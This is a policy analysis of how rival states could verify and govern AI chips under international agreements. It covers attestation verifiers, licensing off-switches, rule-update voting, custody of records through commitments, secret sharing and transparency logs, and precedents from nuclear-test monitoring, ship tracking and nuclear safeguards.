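Adding a neutral third verifier to the American and Chinese ones makes a threshold of two possible, so that a result stands if any two verifiers agree. But when the two rivals disagreed, the neutral state's vote would decide the result, so both would have a strong reason to pressure it. If one of them succeeded, two of the three verifiers would be dishonest, and together they could meet the threshold for a false result.

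For the same reason, adding more verifiers doesn't help if they belong to allies. Suppose the United States and two close allies run three of five verifiers. If China thinks all three might lie together, then for China *f* is 3. The threshold would have to be greater than 3 and at most 2, which is impossible. Safety depends on the size of the largest group that might act together, so a network that looks safe to one state may not look safe to its rival.

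Two rival states could judge attestations separately rather than issue a joint verdict, much as members of the nuclear test-ban treaty draw their own conclusions from shared monitoring data. Each could send its own challenges, or they could create a joint challenge, and both could keep the signed replies. Neither could then prevent the other from reaching a conclusion. If they disagreed about a signed reply, they could compare their reference values, revocation data and rules to find out why. This comparison would not settle a disagreement about timing.

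This arrangement would be less useful to a smaller country that has no verifier of its own and wants a single answer. It also wouldn't be enough for a chip that needs a signed pass before it will run.

### Licensing gives a vote the power to disable chips

Checking produces information about a chip, while licensing decides whether the chip can work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a detailed design for licensing. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling some simple but essential operation. A circuit would create a nonce (a random number used only once) and send it out, usually through the chip's owner. Whoever controlled licensing would sign a licence for that nonce, and the circuit would check the signature and add to its usage allowance. The allowance would be zero when the chip was switched on, and each operation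 would use up some of what had been added. Whenever the allowance was zero, the circuit would block the operation it controlled.

The challenge thus goes in the opposite direction from attestation, with the chip checking a signature from the authority. An authority can therefore disable chips just by doing nothing. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would occupy about 0.5% of the area of an NVIDIA H100, but adding them would require a new generation of chips.

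Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys, so that a thief who stole one could not issue licences. He leaves a full scheme for approval by several parties to future work. He also suggests making licences last for days, so that a broken connection would not immediately stop the chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Requiring several parties to approve a licence can easily have the opposite effect, because a state helps stop a chip by refusing approval. If a chip needs approval from all five states in a network, any one of them can stop it, but if it needs approval from only one, all five have to refuse. When a licence needs *k* of *n* signatures,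 it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the chip. Lowering *k* makes chips harder to disable, but it also makes it easier to license a chip that breaks the agreement.

Harack considers three places to put control over licensing, two of which are the inspected party and the inspecting party. If the inspected party controls it, that party can leave the agreement and keep using its chips, and the inspecting party would need to be sure that it saw every licence. If the inspecting party controls it, the inspected party has more to lose by leaving, but the inspecting party gains political power over the other's hardware. Harack suggests that states might accept this if it applied both ways, as they accept mutual vulnerability in nuclear deterrence.

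Several parties could also share the power to issue licences under a voting rule. If the rule requires consensus, every key holder has a veto, and if five keys are stored in five places, destroying any one of them would prevent further licences. Harack therefore says that states should also seriously consider rules that do not require consensus.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest one such rule, under which a chip would need a licence from only one of several major states and could be disabled only if all of them refused. That would stop the other states from disabling a major state's chips, but it would also let each major state license its own chips even if the agreement forbade it. The rule would therefore be more useful against smugglers than against a major state that wanted to cheat.

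| Licensing rule | Who can keep a chip running | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected party controls licences | Inspected party | Inspected party |
| Inspecting party controls licences | Inspecting party | Inspecting party |
| Consensus of *n* parties | All *n* together | Any one of them |
| *k* of *n* parties | Any *k* together | Any *n* − *k* + 1 together |
| Any one of *n* major states | Any one of them | All *n* together |

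### Who approves changes to the rules?

FlexHEG devices could also enforce rules about what their chips may compute, such as a ban on training very large models without safety checks. The states involved would need a way to change those rules. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign every update, so any one of them can veto it. Smaller states could share one approver's position.

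Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, so that everyone has to install the next one. A device without a valid update locks. Without a further safeguard, this would make a veto very dangerous, because an approver that had secretly found a way round the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update and wait for everyone else's chips to lock.

Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. This creates a loophole if the number is too small. If one approver can extend the old version alone, it could publicly sign stricter rules with the others while secretly extending the old rules for some of its own data centres. If extensions instead need a majority of three approvers, any two can block the third by refusing.

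It would be hard to prove that nobody had signed a secret extension. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a signature proves that someone signed an update, but proving that nobody did would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. They also suggest having chips attest to the version they are running, but a state could claim that the chips with the old version had been lost in transit.

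The main alternative to a veto is a vote in which *k* of *n* votes are enough to change the rules, and some states may have more votes than others. To block a change alone, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes, one more than Aarne and Petrie say. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with 34 can block it, but a state with 33 cannot because the other 67 can all vote in favour. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes for a veto, because the others could otherwise write rules that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country.

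States might find it easier to give up a veto if their chips were always allowed a minimum amount of small computation, even under rules they had rejected. Aarne and Petrie think such an allowance would be very hard to build into early devices, and that major states would still object to losing the ability to do advanced AI research.

The United States and China could require both states' signatures to change the rules but only one to extend the current ones. Either could then block a change, but neither could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. Because either state could secretly sign an extension, each would still need to check which version the other's chips were running.

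States should be especially careful about disabling chips automatically when they fail a location check. According to *5G CATS*, erasing a chip's key after one slow reply would disable honest chips even if the time limit were set at the 99.9th percentile of honest replies. At that setting, one honest reply in 1,000 is too slow, so an honest chip that replied every hour would fail about once every six weeks. The paper proposes looking at a series of failures instead.

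Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one that enforces rules on the chips themselves. If one side detected cheating under a verification agreement, it could stop complying immediately. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass them could get ahead while the other side was still trying to unlock its own chips. Enforced rules might be more stable if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking an agreement, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible in 2025.

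## Who would hold the records, and what could each party see?

A state that suspects cheating will want to review old checks, but running a verifier does not guarantee that it can. Its verifier may have checked only the chips on its own territory, or received the chips' replies without the landmarks' timings. A state could also hold every record without running a verifier. If one American verifier produced all the records and two states kept identical copies, both would have the full history, including any mistakes or lies in it.

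### What the records would reveal

A full record of one check would contain the chip's identity, owner, firmware, and site (or maximum possible distance), along with the time and result. One record is fairly harmless, but a year of records for a whole country would let a rival track the chips of every company and ministry.

Harack calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the information that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. Militaries that see AI chips as a source of power will not want a rival to know where all their chips are, because the rival could target them in a war or plan a cyberattack beforehand. Companies may object less to location checks, but a competitor could use the same records to follow their expansion. A refusal to disclose records is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Harack gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed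 UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

How much a state gives away by registering its chips depends on what its rival already knows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, most of which include a registry of chip locations. It reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so intelligence agencies presumably know more. Still, the figures suggest that a registry would reveal much more about where chips are than about who owns them.

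States could limit the harm by recording less, such as only a chip's signed claim that it is in an allowed area. Harack goes further with a speculative design for military chips. Inspectors from both sides would check a shipping container full of AI hardware, and its owner could then take it anywhere, as long as its sensors kept sending data through a network that hid its location. A rival might still find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and timing the spike in the sensor data.

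### One disputed record under five arrangements

Suppose the United States and China each check the chips on their own territory every day, and the American verifier passes chip 4,117 in Texas on 3 March. In September an informant tells Chinese officials that the chip spent March through May at a secret site. The officials want the record for 3 March, including the chip's signed reply and the landmarks' timings.

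In the simplest arrangement, an American agency keeps one database and China queries it. If China asks about chip 4,117, the agency learns that China suspects that chip, though China could hide its interest by asking about a thousand chips at once. The agency cannot change the chip's reply without invalidating the signature, but it could change the verdict, or a timing measurement if it controls the landmark's key. It could also say that the record no longer exists, and China could not tell whether someone had deleted it on purpose.

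If both states instead received a full copy of every record each day, Chinese officials could look up the chip without telling anyone, and the United States could not take back or change China's copy. But the United States would be telling China where every American chip was each day, assuming US laws on export-control data allowed this. A thief could also learn the chips' locations by breaking into either archive.

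Publishing commitments avoids that disclosure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspecting party gets only hashes, while the inspected party keeps the data and has to produce it when challenged. The same approach could work for attestation records. On 3 March the United States would publish a hash of the record for chip 4,117. In September China would ask for the record and check that it gives the same hash. The United States could not substitute a different record. It could refuse to produce the real one or claim to have lost it, but everyone would see that it had failed to answer the challenge, and the agreement could treat that as a violation.

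China could check records at random instead of waiting for an informant. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching an inspected party that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. For chip records, this would work only if China could recognise a false record.

Nobody can reverse a hash, but Cankaya and colleagues warn that an attacker can guess likely contents, hash each guess and look for a match. Attestation records would be easy to guess. If a record for a given day names one of 10,000 chips, one of 100 sites and one of 10 firmware versions, a laptop could try all 10 million possibilities in seconds. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it and keep that number secret until someone opens the record.

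Commitments leave the United States free to withhold a record, although others will notice. Secret sharing would remove that power. The United States would encrypt each record, give everyone a copy of the encrypted file, and split the decryption key between itself, China and a neutral state so that any two of them could rebuild it. A simple version uses a straight line. If the key is 42, the United States picks a secret slope, say 7, and calculates 42 + 7*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The three parties get 49, 56 and 63. Anyone with two of these points can draw the line and read off the key, 42, at *x* = 0. A single point could lie on a line that starts from any key, so it reveals nothing. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

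China and the neutral state could then open the record for chip 4,117 without American help. If each record had its own key, opening that one would not expose the others. But the two states could also secretly open the whole American archive, so the United States would need to trust the neutral state a great deal.

China, by contrast, would worry that the United States might encrypt a blank file. Harack describes data-centre hardware, inspected by both sides, that could address this by using a key from each side to encrypt everything that leaves the building. Neither side could then read the files without the other's cooperation.

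Joint computation would let the states learn something from their combined records without handing them over. Suppose three states want to know the total number of their chips that missed a check. Each state splits its own count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the subtotal. The subtotals add up to the overall total, but no state has seen another's count. This doesn't work with only two states, because each can subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. The states would also have to limit their questions, since anyone who had one total that included the Texas site and another that left it out could subtract to find that site's count.

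A total would not settle the dispute either, because it might show that one American chip failed on 3 March but not whether it was chip 4,117. The computation could instead answer a narrow question, such as whether the record for chip 4,117 contains a valid signature and a fast enough reply. Baker and colleagues say a compliance test could reveal as little as a yes or no, and the parties could agree to release more if the findings were ambiguous. China would also need to know that the United States had put the real record into the computation. It could check this against a hash published in March.

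States could also run the computation in a protected enclave on an ordinary processor. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a procedure in which each participant checks the enclave's attestation itself before releasing any secrets to it, so nobody has to trust a central verification service. But rival states would again have to agree on whose root key to trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also says this kind of confidentiality is unlikely to withstand a state's full capabilities.

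The table shows who would have power over the records of American chips.

| Arrangement | Who can read them | Who can withhold them | Who can alter them | Who can delete them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American database | United States; China sees only the answers | United States | United States, except for the chips' signed replies | United States |
| Full copies | Both states | Neither, after delivery | Neither, without the copies differing | Neither can delete the other's copy |
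| Published commitments | United States, until it opens a record | United States, but others will notice | Nobody, once the hash is public | United States, but others will notice |
| Secret sharing, two of three | United States; any two key holders | Any two key holders | Nobody, if all three keep the encrypted files | Any two, by destroying their key shares |
| Joint computation | United States; others see only the result | United States, by not taking part | United States, unless it published hashes earlier | United States |

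Secret sharing comes closest to shared custody, though the United States can always read the records of its own chips. Commitments and joint computation, the other two arrangements that hide records from China, would work better together, because the hash in each commitment ties the computation to a particular record.

All three ways of hiding records fail if China's own verifier receives the chips' replies directly, because it can keep them. Harack considers it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data. States that check each other's chips directly should therefore assume that both sides have full copies, whatever the agreement says about deletion.

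None of the five arrangements corrects a record that was false from the start, such as one with a false timing from an American landmark.

### Append-only logs

With millions of records, publishing a separate hash for each would become unwieldy. A transparency log combines the hashes. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a log that makes events available for later inspection and lets readers detect tampering with the history. Websites already depend on such logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) sets out a protocol for publicly logging the certificates that identify websites, so that anyone can notice a suspicious one.

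These logs typically use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. To prove that record C is in a log of four records, A, B, C and D, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The reader hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks whether the final hash matches the published root.

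Each extra layer doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so 20 layers are enough for 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A proof that one record is among a million therefore needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 640 bytes, and contains none of the other records. A similar proof shows that today's log still includes everything in yesterday's, which makes the log append-only. China could save the root from 3 March and use it in September to check the record for chip 4,117. The number of entries would reveal roughly how many chips the United States was checking, unless the operator added dummy entries.

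A dishonest operator could still keep two logs. Suppose chip 4,117 failed its check on 3 March. The operator could show American regulators a log that includes the failure and show China one in which the chip passed. Each log would have its own root and valid proofs. Shiina and colleagues call this a split view. They also describe rollback, in which the operator shows a genuine but outdated version of the log.

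Readers can expose a split view by comparing roots, or they can rely on independent witnesses. A witness is a server that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new log contains everything in the old one. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers can prevent split views by requiring signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust a proof. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions of a split log. This works only if readers rely on the same witnesses. If American regulators trusted only American witnesses and China only Chinese ones, the operator could show each group a different log.

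Witnesses don't need to read the records, which makes it easier for rival states to use outsiders as witnesses, who would see only hashes. Someone else has to check the contents. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that a witness for a firmware log could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. The technology is also fairly mature. Valsorda points out that compatible tools and public infrastructure for such logs already exist.

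An operator that hides entries takes a risk, because it creates a second version of the log that it cannot later merge with the first. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft on logs of users' encryption keys, describes this "forked view" as permanent and easy to detect. To merge the two versions, the operator would have to contradict a root hash it had already published.

If the American verifier discarded the failed check before it reached the log, even honest witnesses would sign a log without it. Shiina and colleagues faced a similar problem with AI services that send users' data to outsiders. Their software records each disclosure and waits for the log to confirm the entry before sending any data. They also tie the software to one log by that log's public key, because two logs running the same approved code would both pass attestation.

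A chip network could likewise treat a check as incomplete until the log confirmed it. It could also require an entry for every scheduled challenge, even unanswered ones, so that missing entries would be easy to notice. The log could give the chip's host a signed receipt for each reply. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an earlier draft of the website protocol, notes that if a log cannot later prove that it contains an entry it signed for, this is evidence that the log has operated incorrectly. These measures help only with registered chips, because unregistered chips never receive challenges.

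### A neutral data centre

If the United States agreed to let China test the record for chip 4,117 but not read it, the two states would need a place to run the test. They could use the separate data centre that Harack, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes for verification computations. A neutral state or an international institution would run it, and in normal operation nothing would go in or out unless both rivals agreed. The United States would supply the record, China would supply the test, and only the result would leave the data centre. Harack suggests that a facility with no outside connections could signal the result with something as simple as a flag visible from a distance.

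The choice of host matters because the host can restrict which people and equipment reach the site, monitor its signals and, in the worst case, seize it by force. Harack favours a state that is not strongly aligned with either side. Several centres in different countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to shut down its centre.

Both sides might fear a raid on the building, so each might also reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device there that can store data. That right makes sense for temporary checks, after which Harack's scheme deletes the sensitive data anyway. In a permanent archive, however, it would let a state about to be caught destroy the evidence and say it had feared an attack. The centre would therefore be better for examining records than for keeping the only copies.

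Harack thinks construction of the centre could begin immediately, but says the main security problems have no publicly known robust solution and become harder when two rivals are allowed to verify the building. Cutting the centre off from outside networks would protect it from hackers. But the equipment that monitors the centre might have to be cut off too, and Harack does not know how the two sides could then be sure nobody had tampered with that equipment. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", though they had in mind a centre that could re-run AI workloads. Checking attestation records takes far less computing power, so a centre that did only that could be much smaller and easier to guard.

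### What happens when a party leaves

If the United States left the agreement, China might still have years of records about American chips. With a single American database, China would have only the answers it had already received. With full copies, China would have all the records, and the United States could not verify a promise to delete them. With commitments, China would keep the hashes, but the United States would no longer have to reveal the records behind them.

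Secret sharing would be riskier for a state that leaves. If the United States left, China and the neutral state would still hold two of the three key shares, enough to open the entire American archive. This might discourage the United States from leaving, but would more likely discourage it from joining. The United States could insist that nobody open a record without its share, but then it could also block any investigation of chip 4,117.

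Old records lose some of their value as chips move and firmware changes, but data centres stay where they are. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the AI training data and user prompts that companies might have to store for verification. They suggest, among other things, keeping the data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if no discrepancies turn up. If states did the same with attestation records, a departing state would leave few records behind, but the record for chip 4,117 would be gone by September. China would still have the hash, which would show only that a record had existed.

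Baker and colleagues also suggest that the inspecting party could choose a random sample of hashes, so that the inspected party would need to keep only the data behind those hashes. If China chose 1% of the hashes, it would have a 1% chance of finding the record for 3 March. But because the American verifier checked the chip every day, China would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one record from the three disputed months.

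## What do shared monitoring systems in other fields show?

Governments have already had to decide who keeps shared monitoring records for nuclear tests, merchant ships and civil nuclear material. For nuclear tests and ships, the United States ran the central computers for several years and then handed the work over. Both systems are therefore useful precedents for a chip verifier that the United States runs at first.

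### Nuclear tests: shared data, separate verdicts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, because some of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. A Preparatory Commission of the states that signed it has built a monitoring system and runs it provisionally. People usually call both this commission and the future treaty organisation the CTBTO. The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, according to CTBTO (2013). Of these stations, 170 measure vibrations in the ground, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 detect the sound of explosions in the ocean, and 80 filter the air for radioactive particles.

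Article IV of the treaty, which the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998) reproduces, places this network under the authority of an international secretariat, but the states that host the stations own and operate them. Russia therefore runs the stations in Russia, just as an American agency would probably run the landmark servers in Texas.

A station sends its readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, either directly or through the host's national data centre. The 50 primary seismic stations transmit continuously, while the 120 auxiliary ones transmit on request from the centre. The centre's software picks out signals and groups them into events, analysts correct the results, and the centre archives the readings along with its bulletins. Every member state can obtain all the raw and processed data and run its own analysis.

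Under the test-ban treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023), states make the "final judgements" on whether an event was a nuclear test. The data centre in Vienna screens out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, and scores how well each event meets the screening criteria. A state that prefers its own criteria can have the centre apply them or have its own software installed on the centre's computers, and the output then counts as that state's product.

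A state with few experts of its own can ask the centre to help identify the source of an event. The resulting analysis also counts as the requesting state's product, although every other member may see it. A chip agreement could offer the same help to a country that has no verifier, without letting the shared centre issue verdicts.

A single member can block some changes to the system, but others can pass over a member's objection. Adding or removing a monitoring technology requires a treaty amendment, which a single vote against can defeat. Moving a station or changing the number of stations is a technical matter. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends such a change, it passes unless a state objects within 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to a conference of all the members, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The states directly affected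 must also agree.

### How the stations protect their data

In 1997, experts from countries including the United States, Russia, China, Iran and Israel worked out how to authenticate the monitoring stations' readings. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) recommends that every station sign its data with a private key that nobody knows. It also recommends tamper-protected housing for the equipment that digitises and signs the readings, and detectors that alert the data centre in Vienna if anyone opens the boreholes or vaults. Under the same recommendations, the host country and the data centre should sign any command they send to a station, and the data centre should keep a copy.

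The experts also described an attack that signatures cannot stop. Someone could hide events from a station by raising the background noise around it, for example by making the ground vibrate. The station would then sign a genuine recording of noise. To catch this, the report recommends that the data centre check, for each event, whether the stations that should have detected it did.

### From Arlington to Vienna

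Scientists from more than 50 countries prepared this system before the treaty existed, meeting in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 as the Group of Scientific Experts. The group adopted every report and procedure unanimously. In *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, North and Stead describe a six-week test in the early 1990s in which four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the same kinds of data in parallel. Reconciling their results proved very complex, and one of the main conclusions was that a single centre would be better.

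The difficulty of reconciling four centres is a warning about only part of the work that a network of chip verifiers would do. Seismic analysis takes a lot of human judgement. At the later prototype centre, analysts rejected about half of the events that the software proposed and added roughly a tenth of the final list by hand. When two teams there analysed the data independently in 1996, they differed mainly over events that were barely strong enough to detect. Two verifiers checking a chip's signature have nothing comparable to disagree about, so the warning applies more to estimates of a chip's location.

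The Arlington site then became the only prototype centre. It belonged to a research centre of the US Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and began continuous operation on 1 January 1995. Over the next five years it listed 99,212 events. Porth (1999) reports in *Sensor stations relay real-time nuclear test data* that the centre detected all the nuclear tests India and Pakistan carried out in 1998 and left countries to draw their own conclusions from the data.

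Although the United States hosted the centre and paid for much of it, foreigners did a large share of the work. By the time of the 1997 report, more than 75 people had worked there over three years, about 40 of them from other countries. Norway and Australia contributed software. A rival state could therefore learn how the system worked by sending staff. NVIDIA gives users of its remote verifier much less opportunity to learn how it works.

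The signatories provided for the handover two months after the treaty opened for signature. In CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), they gave the commission responsibility for the technical tests and told it to arrange an "uninterrupted transition" to the treaty's system. The commission's experts planned the move in seven phases, which went roughly as follows:

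1. The commission would prepare offices in Vienna, buy computers and order a high-capacity line to Arlington.
2. Arlington would send Vienna a live copy of the incoming data and deliver its specialised software in four releases, free of charge.
3. Vienna would recruit and train staff, starting with about 20 trainees in 1997, while Arlington's staff helped to install and run each release.
4. Both centres would process the data until Vienna's bulletins were at least as good as Arlington's.
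5. Vienna would pass a formal acceptance test, and Arlington would stop.

When the commission bought new computers, the experts advised choosing machines compatible with the Arlington software, because others could have required a long conversion and more testing. The Vienna system therefore kept many of the prototype's technical choices along with its programs.

The plan allowed 21 to 34 months, starting in April 1997, to complete the acceptance test. Vienna took over the bulletins and data distribution on 20 February 2000, almost 35 months after the start. Arlington was still delivering the third software release in September 2000 and expected to finish the software in early 2002, so Vienna depended on American developers for about two years after it formally took charge.

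Some American involvement continued after the handover. Hughes Network Systems, a Maryland company, operates the links between the stations and Vienna, according to the US Department of Energy. Because the stations sign their readings, the company could delay or block the data but not alter it. States running a chip network could probably accept an American carrier on the same terms, as long as they had a second route for use in a crisis.

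### The Russian stations in 2019

In the Nyonoksa accident of 8 August 2019, an explosion occurred at a military test site near Severodvinsk, on Russia's White Sea coast. American experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The two nearest of Russia's seven operating radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, then stopped sending data to Vienna. Two more, in Siberia, stopped after 13 August, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Meduza adds that the Defence Ministry, which ran the stations, had also carried out the missile test.

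The Russian authorities vaguely blamed network problems, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019). The Fiji Times reported that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said at first that the organization was working with the operators of two stations to address technical problems. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center, an American research institute, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording but had not sent the data to Vienna. She assumed that Russia did not want others to learn about a release of radiation.

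The stations are unlikely to have stopped sending data by coincidence. The 1997 specifications require a radionuclide station to deliver data at least 95% of the time. If each of the seven stations were out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of four or more being out on any given day would be about 1 in 5,000. However, a fault in a network that the stations shared could have cut off several at once, so the pattern supports the suspicion of deliberate withholding but does not prove it.

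Other states could see that the data had stopped. Under the protocol, the Vienna centre has to monitor the stations' performance and report immediately when one falls below the agreed level. It could also study readings from other stations in the path of any radioactive plume. But nobody could make the Russian stations transmit. The treaty allows the organisation to arrange temporary cover for a station that breaks down, but only if the states directly affected agree. The treaty's obligations were also not yet in force.

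The accident was not a nuclear test explosion, so Russia may have had a reason to hide the data other than concealing a treaty violation. A missing reply from a chip should likewise lead to questions, and perhaps an inspection, before anyone treats it as a violation.

### Ships: records at home and an exchange in between

Long-Range Identification and Tracking (LRIT) lets governments follow merchant ships for safety and security. It is based on a regulation in the Safety of Life at Sea Convention, which is administered by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Equipment on each ship reports the ship's identity and position to a data centre chosen by its flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Some countries run their own centre, while others share one, such as the European Union's, which serves 34 states according to the European Maritime Safety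 Agency's *Is the EU LRIT Data Centre restricted to the EU Member States?*.

The position records stay in these centres. When a government wants the positions of a foreign-flagged ship, its own centre sends a request through the International LRIT Data Exchange to the centre that holds the record. Each government interprets the positions for itself, with no common verdict on what the ship is doing, but it depends on the other centre to report them honestly.

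The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), which coordinates the system, describes it as regulated and closed. Under the regulation, a government may track only ships that fly its flag, ships that intend to enter its ports, and other ships within 1,000 nautical miles of its coast, with exceptions for some national waters. A flag state may also refuse to share its ships' positions with coastal states for security or other reasons. Governments thus agreed in advance on a lawful way to withhold data, which the nuclear-test system lacks. A similar rule for chips might cover a few declared military sites, but it would give a cheating state an obvious place to hide violations.

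EMSA's *LRIT IDE* recounts that in 2007 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee accepted an offer from the United States to design, build and temporarily run the exchange, on the understanding that it would later move to a permanent host. IMSO invited bids in September 2009, and the following year the committee chose EMSA, in Lisbon, as the host. According to the IMO resolution, the United States gave EMSA the source code and operating instructions, and offered technical support during the transfer.

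The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) tested its version of the ship-tracking data exchange separately before taking over from the United States. The move to Lisbon was completed on 18 October 2011, and the new exchange routed its first message that afternoon, according to PortNews' *IMO authorizes EMSA to operate LRIT Data Exchange* (2011). A small body with members from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the exchange and the group of governments overseeing the system had to authorise EMSA to operate it. The United States had offered its old exchange as a backup site, and the committee agreed to continue this arrangement beyond 2013, according to another IMO resolution.

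This transfer was easier than moving a chip verifier would be, for several reasons. The exchange passed messages between centres, so the United States did not have to hand over an archive of data on other countries' ships. Everyone had accepted from the start that American operation was temporary. The new operator also belonged to a group of American allies, and the United States kept a role as backup. The case is good evidence that one operator can pass working software to another, but not that the United States would pass it to China.

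Before Britain left the EU, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency planned to open a national data centre in case British ships could no longer report to the European one. It was due to open on 24 January 2019, two months before the expected exit, according to a notice on Maritime Cyprus. Because the system already had a common way to connect new centres, Britain could leave the European centre and still take part in tracking. States in a chip network would also benefit from being able to run their own verifier, but they would need the manufacturers' data to make it useful.

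### Nuclear safeguards: one instrument and two inspectorates

In the European Union, two inspectorates carry out nuclear safeguards, which are checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. One is Euratom's, which belongs to the European Commission, and the other is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects for its member states worldwide. Their 1973 agreement requires the IAEA to take account of how effective the European system is. The two inspectorates conduct about 60% of Euratom's inspections together and share the cost of verification equipment.

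A camera or radiation detector that serves both inspectorates saves money, spares the plant a second installation and reduces the time inspectors and technicians spend near radiation. But each inspectorate must trust data it did not collect alone. In slides on such arrangements, the IAEA lists three necessary protections: authentication of the equipment, measures that reveal tampering, and authentication of the data. It says that if these are inadequate, the only valid answer to whether anyone has interfered is "I don't know".

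Digital signatures can let two inspectorates share one stream of readings. If the instrument signs each reading inside a sealed housing, both can receive identical copies and check them separately with the same public key.

The weak point is physical access to the instrument, because a technician who opens the housing to recalibrate a detector could change what it measures before it signs the data. The IAEA therefore wants each joint-use arrangement to set out how the partners will handle calibration and routine maintenance. Partners often resent the resulting limits on access and data sharing, and ask why the IAEA does not trust them. The IAEA replies that it could not defend its conclusions if it were unsure of the data behind them.

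The two inspectorates reach their conclusions separately but share some technology. According to *EU Contributions to Safeguards* (2022), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), Euratom draws its own conclusions each year with support from the Commission's research centre, which develops technology that both inspectorates use. A hidden flaw in a shared instrument may therefore lead two honest inspectorates to the same wrong conclusion, much as altered firmware approved by the manufacturer would mislead two verifiers.

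Euratom and the IAEA both want to detect diversion, so their cooperation provides little evidence about what would happen if one of them wanted the checks to fail. Neither has handed the joint system over to the other. The closest case to a change of operator is Britain's exit from Euratom, after which Britain had to run its own national safeguards system.

### How well the comparison fits chips

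| System | Who runs the sensors | Who authenticates and stores the data | Who judges | What has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Host states | Stations sign; Vienna checks and archives; states can take copies | Each state | Move from Arlington in 2000; silent Russian stations in 2019 |
| Ship tracking | Ships, under their flag states | National and regional centres store; an exchange routes requests | Each government | Move from the United States to EMSA in 2011; Britain's exit from the EU |
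| IAEA and Euratom | The inspectorates, sharing equipment | Each inspectorate needs to authenticate the data itself | Each inspectorate | Britain's exit from Euratom |

All three systems share data without requiring a joint verdict, which favours letting rival states judge the same chip evidence separately. But nuclear-test stations can detect a test without the testing country's cooperation. A seismometer in Norway can record an explosion in Russia, and several other countries' instruments will usually record it too. A chip reports only on itself, so if one in Texas stops responding, chips elsewhere can't supply the missing evidence.

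Ships are more like chips, since a ship that switches off its transmitter also disappears from the system. But a smuggled chip can stay in one building for years, while a ship is large, moves in the open and eventually has to enter a port, where officials can see it.

Landmark servers resemble the nuclear-test stations much more closely than chips do. A few dozen landmarks would stand at known, fixed places, and an international team could inspect each one, fit tamper detectors and watch it generate its key. Each landmark could then send its signed timings to every state at the same time. Nearby landmarks could help expose a false reading, though much less reliably than nearby seismometers, because internet delays vary widely.

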